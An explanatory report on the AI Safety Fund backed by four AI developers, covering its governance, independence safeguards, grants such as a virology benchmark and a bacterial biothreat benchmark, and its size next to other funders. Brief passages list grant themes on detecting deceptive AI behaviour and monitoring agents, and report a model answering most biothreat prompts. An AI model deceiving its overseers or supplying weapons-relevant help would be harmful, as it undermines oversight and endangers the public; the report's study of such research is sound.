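# The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund: its independence, its size and its critics

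## Who pays for the AI Safety Fund, who runs it, and what protects its independence?

The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is a grant programme of about $12 million for research on the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build such models, announced it with four philanthropic donors on 25 October 2023. Its grants have gone to universities, non-profit institutes and small firms. Many of the grants pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the fund until 2025, when Meridian ran out of money and began to close. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, has managed the fund since.

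The companies present the fund as a way to pay for independent research, and much of that research concerns their own products. Scrutiny is independent, as the term is used here, when the developer cannot select, direct or silence the people who examine its models or conduct. A fund that takes a developer's money does not automatically meet that standard, but rules can bring it closer if someone other than the developer applies them.

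### The Forum and the launch

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organisations advance the common interests of their members, whereas a 501(c)(3) charity must serve a public purpose. The Forum states that its work benefits the public and that it does not lobby. Member fees fund it, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, who previously ran an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Amazon and Meta now sit on the board with the four original members. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a member must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and must have a track record on safety and a clear intention to contribute.

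The founding companies announced Meserole's appointment and the fund in a joint text, published both as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) and as the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. They argued that AI capabilities had advanced quickly and that academic safety research had to catch up. The fund would support researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups anywhere in the world. Most of the money would go to new evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and to new methods of red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful capabilities and outputs.

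Earlier in 2023, the companies had also signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. They described the fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment, so from the start they had a reason to want it to look independent as well as a reason to want the research.

### The donors and their ties

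The philanthropic donors at launch were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. In later documents, the Forum lists Schmidt Sciences, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, instead of Schmidt himself.

Two of the four philanthropic donors have close ties to AI developers. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations seek to advance A.I. for good*, he and his wife Wendy had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI grant-making intended to speed up science. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The McGovern and Packard foundations draw on the older technology fortunes of the founder of the publisher International Data Group and a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, and neither is linked as directly to the four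 companies. Tallinn has also funded work on catastrophic risks from AI for years, so a stake in a developer doesn't necessarily make a donor lenient toward developers. Still, not all the philanthropic money should be counted as coming from outside the industry.

The split between company and philanthropic money in the fund is not public. The only donor whose share is public is the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which listed a grant of $1,000,000 to the Meridian Institute for the fund, roughly a tenth of the launch total, in *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023). In a footnote to OpenAI's version of the launch announcement, the companies said that Packard intended to give but had not yet formally committed the money. The Forum has since listed Packard among the supporters, without a figure. The companies may therefore have supplied nearly all of the fund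 or only part of it.

### The accounts

At launch the donors put the fund at "over $10 million" and called this initial funding. In OpenAI's version of the announcement, they said they expected further contributions from other partners. The Frontier Model Forum gives the total as $12 million in its report for the 2024 and 2025 financial years. This may not be an increase, since $12 million is also "over $10 million", and the Forum does not explain where any additional money came from. Its web page for the fund still uses the older wording.

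Of that money, $4 million went to 12 recipients in the first round and just over $5.2 million went to 11 recipients in the second. The Forum awarded the second-round grants in November 2025 and announced them on 11 December. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, and the average grant rose from about $333,000 to about $473,000.

In his letter at the front of the same annual report, Meserole gives a higher figure, writing that the Forum, through its partnership with the fund, "allocated more than $10m" for research and methods. The report has no explanation for the difference. The higher figure might include Meridian's costs, money set aside for projects not yet announced, or grants outside the two rounds, since the Forum also mentions "direct funding to grantees" separately from its support for the fund. Any of these would be unremarkable. But the gap is at least $800,000, nearly a tenth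 of what the two rounds awarded, and it affects how much money is left. The fund has up to $2.8 million left if only the announced grants have gone out, but less than $2 million on Meserole's figure.

The Forum's financial page lists operating revenue of $2 million for 2024 and $3 million for 2025, with percentages for programmes, administration and development. The second round of grants alone was larger than the 2025 revenue, so the Forum presumably holds the fund's money apart from its operating budget. It has published no opening balance, running costs or closing balance for the fund.

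### Where a funder could influence the research

A funder can shape research by setting the topics, choosing who gets the money, setting the contract terms, and controlling what is published. Meridian's involvement was the general safeguard at all of these stages. It was a non-profit consultancy, founded in 1997, that worked mainly in areas such as climate, food systems and public health, and it had no AI models of its own to protect. It often appears in the fund's documents as Meridian Prime.

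An advisory committee supported Meridian. The companies announced that it would consist of "independent external experts, experts from AI companies, and individuals with experience in grantmaking". They did not say how many of each there would be, whether the committee voted or only advised, or whether company experts had to step aside when a proposal concerned their employer. Neither the companies nor the Forum named the members in the launch announcement, the later news of grants or the annual report. Including company experts was sensible because they know things about frontier models that outsiders do not, but it also gave the funders' staff a role in a process that was supposed to keep the funders at a distance.

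The companies had the most influence over the fund's research topics, and they exercised it openly. They set its primary focus in the launch announcement, before Meridian had issued any calls. In its own launch notice, copied on the grant-listing site Granted AI, Meridian said it would work "in partnership with the Frontier Model Forum" and draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. The Forum later described the fund's mission as "aligned with" its own mandate, in an early version of its *AI Safety Fund* page.

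The subjects of the second round followed from this. In late 2024, Meridian issued three requests for proposals (RFPs): the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, and its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The call on agents also covered the authentication of synthetic media. Biology and cybersecurity are two of the Forum's own workstreams, but they also worry governments and outside researchers. The biosecurity call's reading list includes papers from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the Forum steered the choice of subjects.

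The calls' omissions matter more. Applicants could propose other topics, but only within each domain, and the calls were for technical research. No call covered research on how a company decides to release a model despite a bad test result. Researchers could send suggestions through an interest form on the website, but it is unknown whether any of them changed the agenda.

**Choice of grantees.** The first round had no open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* calls the recipients "solicited grantees", which means that someone at the fund approached them. This was presumably Meridian, the administrator, perhaps on the committee's advice. The announcement gave no selection criteria.

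Meridian did much better in the second round. Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies could apply for up to $600,000 in biosecurity and cybersecurity and up to $500,000 for work on agents, for projects lasting up to a year. The calls listed eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. None of them rewards a flattering result, but they are unweighted, and "impact", which the fund defined partly as the potential for practical implementation, leaves reviewers plenty of room for judgement. A leftover page header in the two November calls refers to draft terms of reference for a technical review, dated May 2024, so some written procedure for reviewers probably existed. Neither that procedure nor the reviewers' names were published with the calls.

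The fund received more than 100 proposals and financed 11, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Because about nine in ten proposals were rejected, a reviewer who opposed one for an improper reason could easily have cited a legitimate reason instead.

The fund made its most explicit promise against that risk in all three calls, where it said that it is independent of its funders and that critical views of them "will not preclude research proposals from being awarded funds". It is good to have this in writing, but the promise covers only an applicant's opinions at the moment of selection, not what happens if a funded project later produces embarrassing findings. It is also hard to check without the rejected proposals and the reviewers' scores, which funders of research rarely publish.

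Applicants had to satisfy the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign its standard grant agreement. An outsider could learn more about the fund's independence from these two documents than from anything else it produced, but the calls link to both without summarising them. The calls list the policy among the conditions for applicants, so it governed the researchers' interests. It is unclear from the calls whether it also bound reviewers and the company experts on the advisory committee, which matters most. It is also unclear whether the agreement let a funder read results before publication, ask for a delay or end a grant early. A clause allowing this would undo much of what the calls promised, while a clause forbidding all of it would be the strongest protection the fund could offer.

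**Publication.** In April 2024 Meridian promised to publish the outcomes of the first round on the fund's website, with the advisory committee guiding any further publicity. In its 2024 calls for proposals, the fund also asked applicants for a plan to get feedback from other researchers and gave preference to open-source release. Applicants could limit access to work if its unrestricted release could cause harm or compromise privacy, but they had to justify doing so.

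The exception is reasonable, since a detailed test of whether a model can help with a pathogen is itself a hazard. But it also means that somebody decides what the public may see. One first-round product, a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was still awaiting an "information hazard review" when the Forum wrote its annual report, and the Forum did not state who was conducting the review. A researcher with no connection to the companies might well withhold the same material. However, unless the reviewer is known and separate from the sponsor, an outsider cannot tell whether material is being withheld because it is dangerous or because it could harm the sponsor's reputation.

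### The transfer to the Forum in 2025

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced its closure on 12 May 2025, blaming a shrinking pipeline of work and a hostile funding climate for American non-profits. "We're out of runway," said its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, hand over what projects it could to other institutions and finish by the end of September. The Forum dates the announcement to June, probably because that is when the news reached the fund's own supporters. Meridian's exit had no apparent connection to AI, and nothing in its account suggests that the companies pushed it out.

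When Meridian was looking for new homes for its projects, another foundation, a university or a research charity could in principle have taken on the AI Safety Fund, but it went to the Forum. The reason given in a notice on the fund's website, which survives in a copy on an unrelated site, was that the Forum offered "unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could align research spending with emerging safety priorities. Older text lower on the same page still described the fund as "independently administered by Meridian".

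The notice gives some support to the view that the Forum is competent to run the fund. The Forum already knew the grantees and could tell which questions its members were struggling with, and a quick handover allowed the second round to continue. But the Forum's close connection to its members weakens the case for the fund's independence, because an outside administrator was there to offset it. The Forum's board in the 2024–25 report shows how close that connection is.

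| Company | Board member | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
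| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, handling their company's relations with governments and the press. Amazon and Meta each have a seat, although they are not listed among the fund's donors, while the philanthropic donors have no seats. The board oversees the Forum as a whole, and the Forum has not disclosed whether board members see or approve individual grants. Even if they don't, they could still influence the fund, because the people who now manage it answer to them.

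The change came during the second round. Researchers applied in January 2025, when Meridian ran the fund and the fund promised independence from its funders. The Forum made the awards ten months later. It described the selection as "a rigorous review process" but did not say who did the reviewing, so Meridian may have chosen the recipients and left the Forum only to issue the grants, or the Forum may have chosen them itself.

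The Fund no longer has an outside administrator. The Frontier Model Forum does not mention the other older safeguards (the advisory committee, the conflict-of-interest policy, the grant agreement and the promise about critical views) in the December 2025 announcement, the annual report or the current version of its *AI Safety Fund* page. All of them may still be in force, and the agreements already signed with grantees presumably are, but the Forum has not publicly confirmed that any of them are. The annual report also does not mention the separate advisory board for the Forum itself that its founders promised in 2023, which was to include academics and people from civil society. The Forum still publishes the names of the donors, the recipients and the projects.

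The stated purpose has also narrowed. The Forum intends to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. It has not said who identifies the bottlenecks or whether it will hold another open call for researchers. As of August 2026, its page for the fund listed no news after the December 2025 grants and no replacement for Meridian.

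## Has the fund paid for research that examines its own funders?

The AI Safety Fund has paid for tests of its funders' models, and the best known of those tests produced an awkward result for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of its known grants is for research on how the companies themselves behave, such as how they decide that a model is safe to release or what they ask of legislators.

### The grants

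The first round is hard to judge because few of its 12 solicited recipients are known. In April 2024 Meridian promised, in a notice on the Frontier Model Forum's website, to announce their names that July. The Forum's *Annual Report* names two, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, and otherwise gives only the round's themes: biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI. Some of the other recipients' work may be more critical of the companies, although nothing in the themes suggests it.

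The Frontier Model Forum did name the 11 recipients of the second round, whose proposals were chosen from more than 100. The table groups their projects by subject, based on their titles.

| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology | Detection of protein-based biological threats |
| Biology | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
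| Biology | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and human study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
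| Misuse in general | SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Misuse in general | FAR.AI | The gap between model safety and attackers |
| Behaviour of agents | Apollo Research | Monitoring of AI agents |
| Behaviour of agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
| Behaviour of agents | University of Toronto | Sanctions among interacting AI agents |

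Eight of the 11 projects are about misuse and three are about how agents behave. The funders build many of the leading models, so most of this work will probably involve their products. The California project may be an exception, because it seems to be about a detection tool and may not test any developer's model. FAR.AI and Apollo Research, two groups that specialise in AI safety, have the projects most likely to embarrass a developer. For example, if FAR.AI finds that attackers are far ahead of the safeguards on a popular model, the company selling that model will have to explain why.

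### The Virology Capabilities Test

The strongest evidence for the fund's independence comes from its first round of grants. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, used its grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for scoring and comparing models). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that helped to build the test, says in its newsletter (*AISN 52*) that VCT measures how well an AI system can troubleshoot complicated virology procedures. This kind of knowledge is useful for making both vaccines and weapons.

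The test has 322 questions, many of them with photographs or microscope images. In a typical question, a researcher describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Virologists helped write the questions and reviewed them, and the team chose problems that a web search would not solve. The team then tested virologists on questions from their own specialities to compare them with the models.

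Chow reported the results in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, an April 2025 article for Time. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.9% in its June 2024 version to 33.6% in its October version. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, the virologists had internet access, and o3 still beat 94% of them on questions matched to their expertise. An average of 22.1% among specialists is very low, which may mean that some questions depend on details few laboratories know, though the models faced the same questions.

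Models have kept improving on VCT. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled, to about twice the experts' level. Developers were still using the test in November 2026, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed a new model, Beam, among the highest scorers on the text-only questions, on which experts had scored 21.1%. The full test had 279 questions by then, 172 of which needed images.

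The result was unwelcome to the funders, partly because it suggested that three of them were already selling access to expert advice on handling viruses. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, named ChatGPT, Claude, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that it would be "reckless" for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security went further, calling for mandatory evaluation of new models before release. The Effective Altruism Forum summary pointed out that public models had overtaken the experts many months before the test could confirm it, and argued for stricter checks before launch.

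But the test was useful to the companies too. The researchers sent them the results months before publication, which gave them time to prepare safeguards and public statements. OpenAI told Chow that it had added protections against biological misuse to its newest models. Anthropic had published its models' scores without proposing specific measures in response, and Google did not comment. Safety teams at any developer can get the questions, so the companies gained a difficult test that each would otherwise have had to build. A high score also advertises a model's abilities. The Forum seems comfortable with the result, since its executive director cites the test in his annual letter and the report containing the letter links to the Time article.

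Only the Forum's own statement links VCT to the fund. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, that it had supported the test "through its work with the AI Safety Fund", but did not give the size of the grant. Chow's article does not mention the fund. SecureBio also had other funding. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a $4 million grant to it for general support in November 2024, as much as the fund spent on its entire first round. A group with that much backing can risk displeasing a smaller donor. VCT therefore shows that a grantee of the fund could publish bad news about the funders' products, but it is weaker evidence about what a grantee with no other donors would do.

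### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a small research company, built a similar resource for bacterial weapons, called the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. This is the set of prompts that was awaiting an information hazard review. The prompts cover the stages of an attack, and experts grade the model's answers.

Papers about the benchmark came out on 9 December 2025, but the prompts do not appear to be public. The third paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), describes a test of one unnamed open-source model on 1,010 prompts. The model refused only 8.1% of them, although the researchers expected a safe model to refuse most. Its answers were mostly accurate, averaging 7.32 out of 10, but often incomplete. When the researchers counted only answers that were hazardous, accurate and complete, 10% were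 concerning under their stricter threshold and 1% under the looser one. They concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk.

An outsider can't check that conclusion without the prompts or the model's name, and two of the paper's tables seem inconsistent. On a broader measure, which counts an answer if it is either hazardous or both accurate and complete, 47.6% of all answers crossed the stricter threshold. But the breakdown by category puts the figure above 75% in every category, which is impossible if both tables use the same rule. The category table probably uses a looser one.

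The pilot's researchers recommend testing a model both with and without its safety guardrails, because guardrails can hide what the model can do. They tested only a guarded version because they had no access to a model without guardrails. Four of the world's leading developers were paying for the fund, and any of them could presumably have provided an unguarded model.

### The laboratory study

The Forum paid for its largest known experiment on biological misuse directly, not through the AI Safety Fund. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, and the Packard Foundation, which is also one of the fund's donors, co-funded it. The study is easy to mistake for one of the fund's grants because the Forum announced it alongside VCT and gave the fund's email address for questions.

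It was an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

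Access to the models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

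This was a better result for the developers than the VCT scores. Staff from all six of the Forum's member companies had helped design or run the study, but its methods make it unlikely that they influenced the result. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers did lower the threshold for success in virus production after the experiment ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

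The bigger problem is low statistical power. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the tasks than with who paid. A model can answer a written problem for a novice, but a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells.

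When the Forum announced the laboratory study, it said that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. There was good reason for this review, because nobody knew in advance what the study would find, and a detailed account of which steps an AI model had helped beginners complete could have been useful to an attacker.

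The board was less independent than the announcement implied. The paper lists ten members, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, and states that the Forum and Sentinel Bio had one representative each. The board advised on the study's design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct, but they do not explain how the board made decisions or whether the funders' representatives took part in the decision to publish.

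Funders' representatives hold two of the board's ten seats, too few to control it, and the paper appeared just under six months after the last laboratory session, which is quick for a trial of this size. But the board could use its power to withhold dangerous results to hold back embarrassing ones too. Even a delay could be enough, because the companies release new models so often that they could dismiss a result published a year late as a finding about obsolete products. The Forum could have avoided the problem by keeping funders' representatives out of the decision on publication and setting a deadline for it. The board's members are at least public, which is more than the Forum has disclosed about the review of the bacterial benchmark.

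### What the calls left out

The fund's rules excluded many of the questions that a critic of the companies would ask. In the first round, the fund paid only for research on deployed models, meaning those already released to users. It kept that condition in its second-round call on agents and its call on cybersecurity, but not in its biosecurity call, which accepted work on frontier models, their applications and related tools such as software for biological design. All three calls were for technical projects of a year or less.

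Each limit has a practical justification. Outside researchers can usually get access only to deployed models, and tests of those models are easier for others to repeat. Short projects suit a field where results go out of date quickly, and a small fund has reason to specialise.

Together, however, these limits keep researchers away from the companies' decisions. A developer can use a model internally, or discover that it is dangerous, long before the public sees it. Research on deployed models starts only after the company has accepted the risk of releasing them. VCT partly had this problem. Its results were published only about a week after OpenAI released o3, but older models that outscored the virologists, such as the 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been available for months. The one-year limit makes it hard to track whether a developer keeps its safety promises over several generations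 of models. The restriction to technical work rules out studies of lobbying, how companies treat employees who raise concerns, and whether managers override their safety teams.

The grants alone do not show that the companies blocked such research, because the fund's remit is enough to explain its absence. Even an independent reviewer would have had to reject a study of lobbying, since no call for proposals covered it. Researchers who study corporate conduct had little reason to apply, and some would have refused the money anyway. This explanation clears the reviewers more than the companies, which chose the fund's focus on technical testing when they launched it. They may have done so to avoid scrutiny of their conduct, or because their own safety teams needed that kind of research.

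The rejected proposals, which the fund has not published, would be better evidence. Some applicants may have proposed projects that fitted the technical limits but were uncomfortable for a funder, such as checking the safety claims in a company's reports. The case for bias would be much stronger if the fund turned down several strong proposals of that kind, but if it received none, their absence from the list of grants would mean little. Some rejected projects may have gone ahead with other money, since the AI Safety Fund offered to pass strong applications to other donors if the applicants agreed. The Forum could publish the titles of rejected proposals with the applicants' permission.

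## Is the fund large enough to matter?

The AI Safety Fund's $12 million is negligible compared with what its founding companies spend on AI. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety committed nearly $12 million every day in August 2026. But the fund's individual grants are normal in size for the field, and one helped produce a test that developers still use.

### Developers' spending

In 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans up to $205 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips), and Microsoft plans about $170 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together that is up to about $375 billion a year, or $713,000 a minute, so the two companies would spend the equivalent of the whole fund every 17 minutes.

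OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so their operating costs are a better guide. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Those figures imply costs of about $23.5 billion, or $10.6 million an hour, so OpenAI spends $12 million in a little over an hour. Its spending in those three months was more than two-thirds of the $34 billion it spent in all of 2025, as reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

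Anthropic spends less. It had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its costs were therefore about $17 billion, and $12 million would cover about three hours of them.

The fund is small even compared with the companies' forecasting errors. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn roughly 80% more cash for the year than it had earlier forecast. The difference, about $20 billion, would pay for more than 1,600 funds of this size.

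The ratios show that the companies could have made the fund ten times as large with almost no effect on their accounts, but they don't prove that $12 million is too little for the research. A data centre serves paying customers for years, and much of what Alphabet and Microsoft are building will run search, advertising and cloud services. Operating costs include the computing power used to answer customers' questions. University laboratories and small non-profits could not easily spend even 1% of such sums. The comparison also sets a promise made in 2023 against spending in 2026, when the companies were far larger.

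Their spending on their own safety research would be a fairer comparison, but none of the four appears to publish that figure in dollars. Anthropic has come closest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways for developers to report how they divide their computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own split. Safety work took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

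Turning that share into dollars takes some guesswork. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), but this includes the cost of serving customers. If research and development accounted for half of it and the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $270 million of compute in six months, or $1.5 million a day. At that rate, spending on safety compute would have equaled the entire fund in about eight days. If research and development accounted for only a quarter, it would have taken about 16 days.

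The fund may therefore equal a week or two of what one of its four founding companies spends on safety computing, excluding salaries. That is still small, but it is a more reasonable comparison than 17 minutes of spending on data centre construction. Internal safety work also can't replace independent scrutiny, however much a company spends on it.

### Other funders of AI safety

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, operates on a much larger scale than the fund. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $352 million in August 2026, or about $11 million a day, to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

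Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, worth up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives a base of $108 million, with the other $52 million conditional on successful hiring and the need for computing power. The base alone is nine times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

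Other programmes are closer to the fund's size. Schmidt Sciences, one of the fund's donors, described its first round of safety grants in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, covers its smaller schemes in *Grants*. It covers the Alignment Project, an international fund it created, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. EA Funds, which raises money for several grant programmes, gave totals for its Long-Term Future Fund when it announced that fund's closure. The table uses the funders' own figures.

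| Programme | Amount | Kind of figure | Source of money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | $12 million | One-off total, of which about $9.2 million awarded in two announced rounds | Four AI developers and four philanthropic donors | 2023–2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | Commitments for one year | Mainly Good Ventures, a private foundation | 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | Commitments for one year | Mainly Good Ventures | 2025 |
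| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1 billion | Forecast of commitments for one year | Mainly Good Ventures | 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | One-off grant, $108 million of it unconditional | Mainly Good Ventures | 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | $10 million | One-off first round, awarded to 27 projects | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | February 2025 |
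| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 a project | Size of each grant, with no total on the institute's page | UK government | From March 2025 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | One-off total, with the first 60 projects chosen | Governments, philanthropies and companies | 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million | Total awarded in more than 820 grants | Donations | 2017–2026 |

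Coefficient Giving's yearly figures count commitments, which are often paid over several years, so they are larger than the cash its grantees received in those years. Its 2026 total presumably includes the Resolution grant. The $10 million from Schmidt Sciences is a minimum, because its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists another 20 projects without amounts. The AI Security Institute has chosen 20 projects for its Systemic Safety Grants, but its page lists no total.

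The AI Safety Fund's $12 million comes to about $4 million a year over the three years since its launch. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away money at almost the same rate for nine years, mostly in much smaller grants. The AI Safety Fund has not kept up with the growth of other funders. Its entire $12 million equaled about 7% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in 2024, but is only about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

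That percentage understates the fund's importance in its own specialty. Coefficient Giving's total covers alignment research, security and training for newcomers to the field, whereas the AI Safety Fund has concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. The fund probably provides a larger share of the money for such testing, although nobody seems to have published a total.

The larger funders can also be faster. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited about ten months for awards worth half as much in total.

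Several of these funders have ties to developers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of that project's total. The grant was more than 60% of everything the AI Safety Fund has ever had, and probably larger than OpenAI's share of the fund. OpenAI said its money would not influence how the Alignment Project chose research. This promise is easier to believe than it would be if OpenAI had set up the selection process itself, because the AI Security Institute already had a process and a pool of proposals that experts had reviewed.

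Schmidt Sciences has arranged for OpenAI to give its grantees access to models, and one of those grantees, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. More of the field's money may soon come from the same companies, as Resolution expects an influx through the OpenAI Foundation and from people enriched by Anthropic's stock-market listing. A researcher who turns down the AI Safety Fund to avoid developers' money may therefore find that another funder's money also comes partly from developers, though a different organisation would choose the projects.

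### What one grant buys

The fund's average grants, about $333,000 in the first round and $473,000 in the second, are ordinary sums for AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences gave its first 27 projects an average of about $370,000, and the Alignment Project typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants were smaller, averaging about $43,000.

The AI Safety Fund's average second-round grant was about 74% of the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024, according to Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*. The real gap may be wider. The fund's second-round projects last a year at most, while federal health grants often run for several years, and Matias and Epps do not specify whether their figure covers one year or a whole project.

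Matias and Epps, who study technology's effects on people, were criticising a different programme, OpenAI's offer of up to $2 million for research on AI safety and well-being in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. They called it "grantwashing", meaning that a company gives a trivial sum to research that will fail because the company withholds the information and resources the researchers need. They cited Meta's 2019 offer of $50,000 grants to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being as a precedent.

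Matias and Epps argued that such small grants do more harm than giving nothing. Underfunded studies produce inconclusive results, which other scientists must spend time correcting, and a company facing lawsuits can benefit from the confusion. Researchers also lose credibility by taking the money. In Matias and Epps's own work, grieving families who blamed technology companies for a death refused to talk to scientists those companies had funded.

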